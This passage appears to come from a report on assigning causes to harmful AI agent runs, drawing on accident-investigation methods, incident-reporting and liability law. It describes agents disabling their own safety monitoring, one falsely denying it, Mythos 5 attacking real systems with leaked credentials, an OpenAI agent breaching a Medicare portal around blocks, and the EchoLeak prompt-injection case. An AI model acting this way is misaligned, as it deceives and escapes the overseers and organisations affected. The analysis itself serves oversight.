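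On October 20, OpenAI described two cases that it could not satisfactorily explain. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that this might be harmless over-persistence. Reporting that the cause is still unclear is legitimate, and more useful than giving a confident explanation based on the agent's reasoning. The false denial also shows why investigators need logs that don't depend on the agent's account.

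Most of these findings come from organisations with a stake in the result. Anthropic examined its own models, AISI its own test and OpenAI its own agents. In August, Redwood Research and METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published a brief investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic has given METR access to its transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. When AISI published its October study, it was still sharing material with METR, and METR's review of that incident was still to come.

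### Whether anyone named a responsible step

Neither Anthropic nor AISI named a single responsible step. Anthropic said the proximate cause was the faulty setup that exposed real systems, and it also identified two tendencies of its models. AISI identified a set of conditions in August, and in October it identified the model's habit of reasoning towards convenient conclusions.

The Mythos 5 run with 1,881 actions shows why it is hard to defend choosing a single step as the responsible one, since rival definitions of that step pick out different parts of the run. As in the invented case of the deleted volume, the agent misread its surroundings and then followed a plan that might have been acceptable if the reading had been right. Anthropic thinks that publishing the package could have been the intended solution inside the exercise.

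| Definition | Candidate | What an investigator would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Last harmful act | Use of the leaked credentials, from action 1,456 | Nothing, since the record shows it |
| Earliest decisive error | Dismissing signs that the internet was real, action 82 | Evidence that a correction would have lasted |
| Skipped check | No systematic test of whether the internet was real, after action 30 | A rule that required such a test |
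| Largest rise in the chance of harm, or point of commitment | Unknown | Reruns to the end from many points |

Action 82 is the best candidate for a mistake in the ordinary sense. The model had just noted that the site looked like the real internet. It wrote that publishing there would be wrong if the site was real, then decided that the site was probably a simulation. But it kept reaching the same conclusion for hundreds more actions, so a better decision at action 82 might only have delayed the attack.

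The tendencies Anthropic named are more useful to a developer than a step number, because training can change a tendency and the same behaviour appeared in other runs. They are less informative about a particular run. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs for AISI, and presumably had the same tendencies in the other 34. To explain why one run ended in an attack and another didn't, an investigator would have to find where they diverged, then continue the runs to the end from just before and just after that point.

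## Causes outside the trajectory

An agent is often able to do damage because of decisions people made before the run began, such as which systems it could reach. Finding the step at which a harmful run diverged from a harmless one doesn't identify those decisions. Investigators of aircraft and factory accidents have studied such decisions for decades, and many doubt that an accident has one root cause.

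### Chains of events

Investigators traditionally treat an accident as a chain of events, each leading to the next. They work backwards to the event that started the chain, call it the root cause and look for a way to prevent it. A trajectory is also a chain of events, so someone looking for the responsible step can easily take the same approach.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that choosing a root cause is arbitrary and can be dangerous. One of her examples is the DC-10 airliner. In 1972, a DC-10's cargo door opened in flight over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed, damaging the control cables. The pilot landed the plane. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door and looked only for a way to stop handlers from forcing it. But the door could look closed when it wasn't, and the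 cockpit warning could fail. Almost two years later, the cargo door opened on a full DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died.

The manufacturer's account would have passed the but-for test, because a properly closed door would have stayed shut. It was a defensible explanation of one flight, but it led to no change in the design.

Investigators can also agree on the events but disagree about what connects them. In 1995, a pilot approaching Cali, Colombia, asked to use the approach for a radio beacon called Rozo, then typed "R" into the navigation computer. The computer selected a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains and crashed. Leveson lists seven possible explanations for the wrong entry. One is that the pilot was rushing and didn't check the new course. Another is that the printed chart used "R" for Rozo, while the computer needed the full name. An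 agent's log can likewise record that the agent misread a volume list without showing whether the fault lay in the names, the tool or the model.

### Layers of defence

In the 1990s, the psychologist James Reason popularised a different picture, often called the Swiss cheese model. An organisation has several layers of defence, each with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are mistakes by the people doing the work, and others are weaknesses that designers and managers left in the system, perhaps years earlier.

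The 1984 disaster at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had causes outside the immediate sequence of events. Water entered a tank of toxic methyl isocyanate, and the escaping gas killed at least 2,000 people. The Indian government blamed a worker who had washed out some pipes without a required safety disk in place. But the plant had also switched off the tank's refrigeration to save money and raised the temperature alarm's threshold from 11°C to 20°C to match. The water curtain meant to catch escaping gas reached only 40 to 50 feet, while the gas came out at 108 feet.

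Layers of defence offer less protection if one decision can weaken several of them. Three independent layers that each fail one time in ten will all fail together one time in 1,000. If a single round of budget cuts would disable all three, the chance of all three failing is at least as high as the chance of those cuts.

### Safety as a control problem

Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, adds that accidents can happen when every component works as designed. In the deleted-volume case, the storage system correctly carried out a valid command. Her model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), therefore treats safety as a problem of control rather than of broken parts.

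A controller, which can be a person or a program, acts on a model of the current situation and updates that model with feedback. The agent is a controller whose model included the false belief that the volume held test data, and the storage system gave it no feedback to correct this. The people who configured the agent are also controllers, with their own beliefs about what it does and their own sources of feedback.

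CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) applies this model to accidents. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* work through the 2006 crash of Comair Flight 5191 in Lexington, Kentucky, using an analysis by Paul Nelson, a pilot at the airline. In outline, the procedure has five steps.

1. Name the loss, the hazard and the safety rule that the whole system should have enforced. Here, the rule was that aircraft must not take off from the wrong runway.
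2. Examine the physical equipment. Nothing on the aircraft had failed, but the runway was too short for it.
3. Examine whoever controlled the equipment directly, recording their duties, unsafe actions, mistaken beliefs and circumstances. The crew thought they were on runway 22 but were on runway 26. It was dark, the two runways looked alike from their position, and their chart didn't match the current taxi route.
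4. Move up to the organisations that shaped those circumstances. The airport had faxed a local notice to the airline, which didn't include it in the crew's flight papers. A single air traffic controller was doing two jobs, although verbal guidance called for two people.
5. Look for missing communication and feedback. The airport expected pilots to report anything confusing but had set up no channel for such reports.

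### Hindsight

The slides list hindsight bias as a common trap in explaining accidents. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of an obscure nineteenth-century war and asked how likely each possible outcome had been. People rated an outcome as more likely if he had told them it was the real one. In 1991, Robert Caplan and colleagues showed anaesthetists medical cases that were identical except that the patient's injury was either temporary or permanent. The share of ratings that were "appropriate" for the care was about 30 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

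A reviewer who knows the customer data were lost will probably judge the skipped backup check more harshly than one who reads the same steps without knowing the outcome. A simple precaution is to give some reviewers the transcript only up to step 4, mixed with similar extracts from harmless runs.

MIT OpenCourseWare's slides also recommend assuming that people acted reasonably given their goals and information. This assumption works less well for agents. An investigator should reconstruct what the agent could see, but the agent may not have responded reasonably to it. Mythos 5, for example, repeatedly dismissed good evidence that its targets were real.

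### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's log, video of the operator and her phone records. The table summarises the log from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

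| Seconds before impact | What the driving system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman by radar and classified her as a vehicle; the car was travelling at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object that would stay still |
| 4.2 | Reclassified her as a vehicle, again standing still |
| 3.9 | Predicted that this "vehicle" would drive along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
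| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle standing still |
| 2.5 | Predicted that the bicycle would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Reclassified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Recognised a bicycle in its path, found that it could no longer steer around it and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
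| 0.02 | Handed over control as the operator turned the wheel, at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Several design choices explain these entries. Whenever the system changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. It didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay to avoid sudden braking after false alarms. The system was also not designed to brake hard when braking could only make a collision less severe.

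The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again with about one second left. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction at that time. The board concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as further factors.

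The evidence about Uber was extensive. About five months before the crash, it had gone from two operators per car to one. Uber rarely reviewed the video from its operator-facing cameras, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in less than a year. It had no dedicated safety manager. It had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving because the Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other.

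Simulations then tested some of these factors. Volvo modelled 20 variations of the woman's path with its braking system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. Both companies had an interest in the results, and Volvo assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got similar results with a real car of the same model and a crash dummy.

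These tests changed the car's configuration instead of a single decision. Replaying the log with the original software would presumably have produced the same classifications and delay.

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson argues that separating direct from contributory causes has no better basis than choosing a root cause. The Tempe report partly supports this criticism. It lists the operator first among the causes, but it also concludes that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and all six of its recommendations are for organisations. Another operator in the same job might well have become distracted too.

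### Frameworks for AI agents

Ezell and colleagues adapted this tradition to AI agents. Their framework has three classes of cause.

| Class | What it covers | The deleted volume |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, scaffolding | The scaffolding passed on a deletion command without requiring a check |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the available information | The agent had more access than the job needed |
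| Cognitive errors | Failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or action | The agent misread the list and skipped the check |

They then identify the information an investigator needs to test these possibilities. Activity logs should cover every component, including the filters around the model. System documentation should include changes between versions, and investigators may need access to the same version of the system. Information about tools should cover how the agent gained access to them and what state each tool was in before, during and after use. Every incident report should include some of this information, while companies should keep the sensitive parts for investigators who request them. Under some customer agreements, the AI company stores no data, which could make a full investigation impossible.

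In the EchoLeak vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal private data. Public accounts don't show whether the model mistook the instructions for the user's request or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. The distinction matters because the two failures would probably need different fixes.

However, the framework omits staffing, budgets and deployment approval, so an investigator could complete all three classes without asking who decided to use the agent. An investigator using CAST would ask that question.

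Later work has not gone much further on causes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) says incident analysis in AI safety is at an early stage. It describes work by Mylius in which language models read incident reports and suggest causes for a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could produce a loss. *AIR* (2026) presents a system that detects an agent's incident, repairs the damage where possible and writes a rule to prevent a repeat. That is useful, but a rule against one deletion would leave the broad permission in place. Older industries have similar problems. According to the Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026), international regulators still want more rigorous analyses of underlying causes.

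The NTSB is an obvious model for an independent body that investigates AI incidents, and the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed such a body, a national algorithm safety board, in the 2010s. It would still depend on the companies for much of its evidence. Uber gave the NTSB the sensor data and a playback of the crash, and the NTSB could check some of this against Volvo's recorders. Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse AI incidents in depth. An AI agency would need staff who can restore a run and change its configuration, and the authority to obtain the model version involved.

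### CAST applied to the deleted volume

In the deleted-volume case, the safety rule is that no test job may destroy production data. The storage equipment worked. The table adds some plausible details about the people around the agent.

| Controller | Unsafe action | Mistaken belief | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Deleted the volume without a backup check | The volume held test data | A warning that customers were using the volume |
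| Engineer who set up access | Let the agent delete any volume on the shared storage | Test jobs touch only test volumes | A report of permissions that the agent had but didn't need |
| Author of the runbook | Required a check that no software enforced | Whoever deletes a volume will follow the runbook | A count of deletions without a check |
| Manager who approved the deployment | Allowed deletions without human approval | Successful trials showed that the agent was safe | Trial results that covered skipped checks as well as freed space |

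Replaying the agent's steps can't reveal the effect of the last three rows, because every rerun has the same permissions, the same unenforced runbook and the same approval policy. To measure the effect of a configuration *c*, an investigator has to compare it with an alternative *c*′ and let the agent decide every step afresh under both:

effect of *c* = P(harm | *c*) − P(harm | *c*′)

More reruns under *c* only make the first term more precise. The next table shows how different changes would affect the chance of losing the data, using the earlier probabilities of 30% for the misreading, 50% for the skipped check and 95% for the deletion.

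| Change to the configuration | Chance of loss |
|---|---|
| None | 14.3% |
| A person approves each deletion and stops 80% of the wrong ones | 2.9% |
| Clearer volume names reduce misreadings to 3% | 1.4% |
| The storage system refuses any deletion without a backup check | 0% |
| The agent has no permission to delete production volumes | 0% |

Shah's replay operations can test clearer names by changing the tool's reply. Testing the other changes requires an environment with different permissions or approval rules. No replay can show why the manager accepted trials that measured only freed space, so the investigator needs documents and interviews to find out.

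The permission also matters because the agent will do the same job again. The careful agent described earlier has a 1% chance of deleting the wrong volume on each job. Over 100 independent jobs, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The responsible step might differ between losses, but the permission would be the same.

### When everyone is responsible

A systems account can spread responsibility so widely that nobody has to answer for the loss. The engineer can point to the runbook, its author to the manager, and the manager to the company that trained the model. Leveson herself lists diffusion of responsibility and authority among the factors behind the Texas City refinery explosion. So an inquiry that only lists contributors could leave an organisation with that same weakness.

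Such lists can also be too general. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's slides, accidents almost always involve operator error, flawed management decisions, design flaws, problems with safety culture and gaps in regulation. If so, finding all of these in a particular case adds little to what the investigator could have guessed. The stopping point also remains arbitrary in CAST, since somebody still has to decide how far up the organisation to go. Leveson reports that scientific evaluations of the new tools are only beginning. Much of the case for them rests on past accidents that analysts examined in hindsight.

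When an inquiry traces harm to a specific step, it can test that finding by replaying the run, but it is much harder to say what result would count against "poor safety culture" as a cause.

The Tempe inquiry shows that the two approaches can work together. Investigators used the second-by-second log to identify specific design choices, which the companies could change and test, and addressed each recommendation to the organisation that should act. Investigators of an agent run could likewise name who had the power to change each cause outside the trajectory and, wherever possible, rerun the agent with that change. They might still include budget pressure in their findings without such a test, but with less confidence than a permission whose removal prevents the loss.

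## What laws, regulators and courts ask of the evidence

An investigator can rerun an agent with different permissions only if someone kept a record of the original run and hands it over. A company that may have to pay for the damage has little reason to do either, so whether it does depends largely on what the law requires.

### Logging duties in the EU

The EU AI Act requires logs from "high-risk" AI systems, which include systems used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks, to monitoring the system after release, and to monitoring by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

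Article 12 doesn't specify how detailed the logs must be. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's unfinished compliance notes, gives nearly the same list as the minimum for automatic logging in general. A company that read the law this way could log when its agent ran without recording anything it did.

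Article 12 is better read as requiring a log to contain enough to identify a risk. In the deleted-volume case, that would include which volume the agent deleted and probably the list it had read. But Article 12 requires a record of events, so a log could comply and still lack the exact prompts, the model version and the copy of the environment that a replay also needs.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI systems share the work. Many serious failures in such work come from unclear delegation or poor oversight, which system logs don't show. If a manager had approved the deletion, for example, the tool log would look the same whether the manager had examined the volume or seen only the agent's summary.

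Articles 19 and 26 require the provider (the company that supplies the system) and the deployer to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. That is short compared with the several years people often have to sue.

None of these duties applies yet. The amendment that postponed them, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the duties will apply from December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. An agent that frees disk space for an ordinary business would probably not count as high-risk even then.

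### Reporting an incident

Three laws require AI companies to report serious incidents to an authority.

| Law | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days after learning of the incident; 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
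| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Cal OES, the state emergency office that receives the reports. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Article 73 will have little practical effect until the postponed rules on high-risk systems apply.

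Under Article 73, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The outer deadline applies even if the provider is still unsure. It may file an incomplete report first and must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule matters because companies often react to an incident by patching the agent first, and a replay requires the original version.

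California requires much less. According to the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, an incident report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to explain the cause, and amending the report after learning more is optional. The RAISE Act, as the New York legislature first passed it, required the first three of these.

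California's threshold is also high. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), reportable incidents include a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* describes this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The deleted volume would not qualify unless the lost data were extraordinarily valuable.

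It is reasonable not to require a cause within 15 days. Anthropic withdrew its first explanation of its incidents after about six weeks, so a law requiring an early answer would have made it file the wrong one. But regulators also need the later, better explanation, and only the EU law requires a complete report after an incomplete one.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models comes closest to asking companies to identify the responsible step. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to report the chain of events behind a serious incident and to provide a root cause analysis that covers the model outputs that led to the incident, the inputs, and any safeguards that failed. The code doesn't prescribe a method for finding the cause, so a company could base its analysis entirely on a language model's reading of the transcript.

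### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages released to parliament.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent, which had been asked to research medical spending, retrieves non-public data from the portal | 0 |
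| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's security team finds the email in an inbox for tips from the public | 84 |
| September 15 | The team confirms that the portal was vulnerable | 88 |
| September 19 | By this date, the prime minister's office knows | 92 |

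OpenAI executive Jason Kwon told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone, but had since learned that it was better to give notice with partial information (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email.

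If OpenAI discovered the breach on August 12, a deadline of 15 days from discovery would have required a report by August 27, two weeks earlier than OpenAI made one but still 69 days after the breach. Most of the delay came before OpenAI had documented the incident. No reporting deadline can shorten that part, but monitoring the runs as they happen could. SB 53 probably wouldn't have required a report in any case, since nobody was hurt and the known damage was small.

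The delay also affected the evidence, because for 83 days Services Australia had no reason to save the portal's logs or a copy of its configuration. It isn't publicly known how much survived, but an inquiry that starts that late has to rely more on the developer's account. OpenAI wrote in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* later reported that it had accessed them. An agency with its own records from that night could have checked OpenAI's statement straight away.

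Outsiders had even less evidence. Martin (2026) reported on September 25, in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, that neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had said that the agent found a way around repeated blocks, but archived copies of the portal's code suggested that the site itself sent visitors to a page that needed no login. The file Martin quotes dates from April 2025, 14 months before the breach, so it is weak evidence of how the portal worked that night. OpenAI's email, made public later, described the model making the server carry out instructions, which goes well beyond reading an open page.

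If the agent kept going after the portal refused its requests, OpenAI's training and monitoring come under scrutiny. If the portal let anyone in, the agency's configuration was also a cause. Comparing the agent's log with the server's log could largely settle which happened.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. The government accepted all 18 recommendations, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review itself created no reporting duty and set no start date. Stanciuc's *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (2026) reports that Australia will create a regulator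 and require AI companies to report hacks.

### Cause and fault in a lawsuit

A regulator wants to know what happened, while a person who has suffered a loss usually wants compensation. In an ordinary negligence claim, the claimant has to prove that the defendant was at fault, meaning it took less care than a reasonable person or company would have, and that this lack of care caused the loss. Courts usually apply the but-for test to causation. As in other civil cases, the claimant has to show that each point is more likely than not.

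Nobody can sue the agent, because it isn't a legal person. A claim has to concern something a person or company did or failed to do, such as letting an agent on a test job delete production storage.

Reruns under two configurations can help with causation. Let *p* be the chance of loss under the defendant's configuration and *q* the chance under the one a careful company would have used. If the careful configuration never causes a loss that would not otherwise have happened, the share of losses it would have prevented is

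(*p* − *q*)/*p*

In the deleted-volume example, *p* is 14.25%. Having a person approve each deletion lowers the chance to 2.85%, which prevents 80% of the losses, so approval would probably have prevented this loss. A warning message that lowered the chance to only 10% would have prevented 30% of the losses, and a claim based on its absence would probably fail.

The share of harmful runs attributable to the defendant's configuration exceeds one half when that configuration more than doubles the risk of harm. Some US courts have used this threshold in cases about drugs and toxic chemicals. Critics object that a frequency among similar cases doesn't prove what happened in one of them, and the same objection applies to reruns of an agent.

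### The EU's new product liability rules

Under product liability, the claimant doesn't have to prove fault, only that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and the 1985 rules still cover older products.

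Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or loss of data not used for professional purposes. The company whose volume the agent deleted therefore could not claim. A customer who had stored family photographs on that volume might be able to claim against the maker of the agent and possibly the maker of the model inside it. If both are liable, the customer can recover the full amount from either one, leaving the two makers to divide the cost between them.

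Under Article 9 of the directive, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds if the claimant has shown enough to make the claim plausible. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate. Article 10 allows courts to presume some of what the claimant would otherwise have to prove.

| The court presumes | If | In the deleted-volume case |
|---|---|---|
| A defect | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | The maker withholds the record of the run |
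| A defect | The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A law had required a safeguard against such deletions |
| A defect | An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | An agent on a test job deletes customers' data |
| Causation | The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The agent could delete storage without a backup check, and the data are gone |
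| Either or both | Proof is excessively difficult, for instance for technical reasons, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | An expert shows that the agent often skips checks but can't say which step was responsible |

The rule in the last row matters most for long agent runs, because a claimant can win under it without identifying the responsible step. Under the directive's preamble, a claimant need not explain how the AI system works to show that proof is too difficult.

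The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, and a company might offer a replay to do so. For instance, it could try to show that the data would have been lost even with the backup check. The presumptions therefore shift much of the work of attribution to the party that has the model and the logs.

The rule in the first row also gives companies an imperfect reason to keep records. It covers evidence that the defendant has and won't disclose, and courts will have to decide how to treat evidence that the defendant lawfully deleted after six months. A claim can come much later than that, because claimants generally have three years from when they learn of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and up to ten years from when the product reached the market.

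### Companies answer for the systems they use

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that passengers could apply for a bereavement fare after buying a ticket. The airline's policy did not allow this, and Air Canada refused the refund. It argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812 including interest and fees.

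The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, but the tribunal could decide the case from the wrong answer, the customer's reliance on it and the refused refund. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply easily to an agent that promises a customer a refund.

In a Singapore case, how the system worked internally did matter. In 2017, a trading program belonging to B2C2 sold cryptocurrency on Quoine's exchange at about 250 times the market price, after a fault on Quoine's side. Quoine reversed the trades, arguing that they rested on a mistake B2C2 must have known about. The Court of Appeal ruled against Quoine in 2020. Because the program followed fixed rules, the majority looked at what its programmer had known when writing it. This approach is hard to apply to a language model, since nobody wrote a rule that made the agent misread the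 volume list.

Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault.

### When a claimant needs the exact step

An injured customer can often win without proving which step caused the harm. In *Moffatt*, the harmful output was enough, and under the new directive a presumption may take the place of that proof. In the deleted-volume case, the customers could rely on the company's contractual promise to store their data and leave the company to find out why its agent deleted the data.

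The responsible step matters more when the defendants argue among themselves. If the company that used the agent has paid its customers, it may try to recover the money from the software's maker. The maker will blame the confusing volume names, and the company will blame the agent's misreading of them. A replay with clearer names could show how much the names contributed, but whatever it shows, the contract between the two companies may decide who pays.

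Some negligence claims depend on a particular safeguard. A claimant who argues that the software should have enforced a backup check, for example, has to show that the check would have caught the error. The claimant therefore needs to know what the check would have found and how the agent would have responded, but doesn't need a full ranking of every step.

Criminal cases are harder to prove because many offences require intention or knowledge. The Australian government is considering whether the Medicare breach broke the law. A prosecutor might be able to use the agent's log to show that the agent worked around a refusal, but would still need evidence about what people at OpenAI intended or knew.

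### What courts require of expert and machine evidence

In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires a party offering expert evidence to show that the evidence more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court listed questions judges may consider, including whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it is wrong and whether experts generally accept it.

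The answers to these questions would weigh against relying on a language model's choice of the responsible step. Researchers have tested models on this task, but even the best recent ones named the wrong step in most long failed runs, and the error rate for harmful runs is unknown. A known error rate doesn't help the party offering the evidence if the method is usually wrong. An expert could still use a model to find passages worth examining, then give an opinion based on the logs and on tests.

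Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to machine-generated evidence presented without an expert, except for the output of simple scientific instruments. This would prevent parties from avoiding those requirements by leaving out the expert. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The rule is not in force, and on the usual timetable it could not take effect before December 2027.

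English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not, which can lead them to trust faulty records. More than 900 people who ran local post offices were convicted of offences such as theft and false accounting, many on the basis of figures from Horizon, a faulty accounting system. The defendants often had no access to the records that would have exposed the faults. An agent's log raises the same problem if only the agent's maker can check it.

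A replay has a better chance of meeting Rule 702 than a model's opinion, because it is a test that another expert can repeat. The court should still be careful if the defendant ran the replay. The defendant chooses the model version, the simulated tools and the number of reruns, and each can affect the result. Shah's rule, for instance, can yield a different step after 200 reruns than after 20, and a company that tried both could present whichever result suited it better.

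The opposing expert should therefore receive the plan the defendant wrote before starting, the replay certificate and the results of every rerun, and should be able to run further tests.

### Access, trade secrets and privacy

An injured person usually has none of this material. PM&C notes that AI developers have the clearest view of their models' behaviour. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for incidents. Few claimants could afford to search even a small part of that data, so they depend on the company to identify the relevant run.

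Incident reports won't fill the gap in California. According to CalMatters (2025), the public can't obtain them through records requests, and even the versions sent to legislators and the governor may omit what companies call trade secrets. From 2027, the state will publish an annual summary, but it will be anonymous and aggregated, so it could show that agents often skip checks but not whether one of them deleted a particular customer's data.

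Courts can do more. US judges routinely order companies to produce confidential documents under protective orders, which limit who may read them. In US federal courts, a party that can foresee a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve its electronic records. A company that receives a customer's email complaining about lost data should therefore stop routinely deleting the agent's logs.

Privacy is harder to protect, because the logs contain information about people uninvolved in the case. In the copyright suit by *The New York Times* and others against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in 2025 to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, and later to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Removing those details worked for a case about patterns across many chats, but it would work less well for a replay, which needs the original text.

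A court could appoint a neutral expert to restore a single harmful run on the defendant's own machines. The expert would see the full record, run the tests both sides requested and report the results, without moving the model or the customers' data off those machines. The expert would still have to check that the defendant had supplied the right model and a complete record, preferably against logs that someone else kept.
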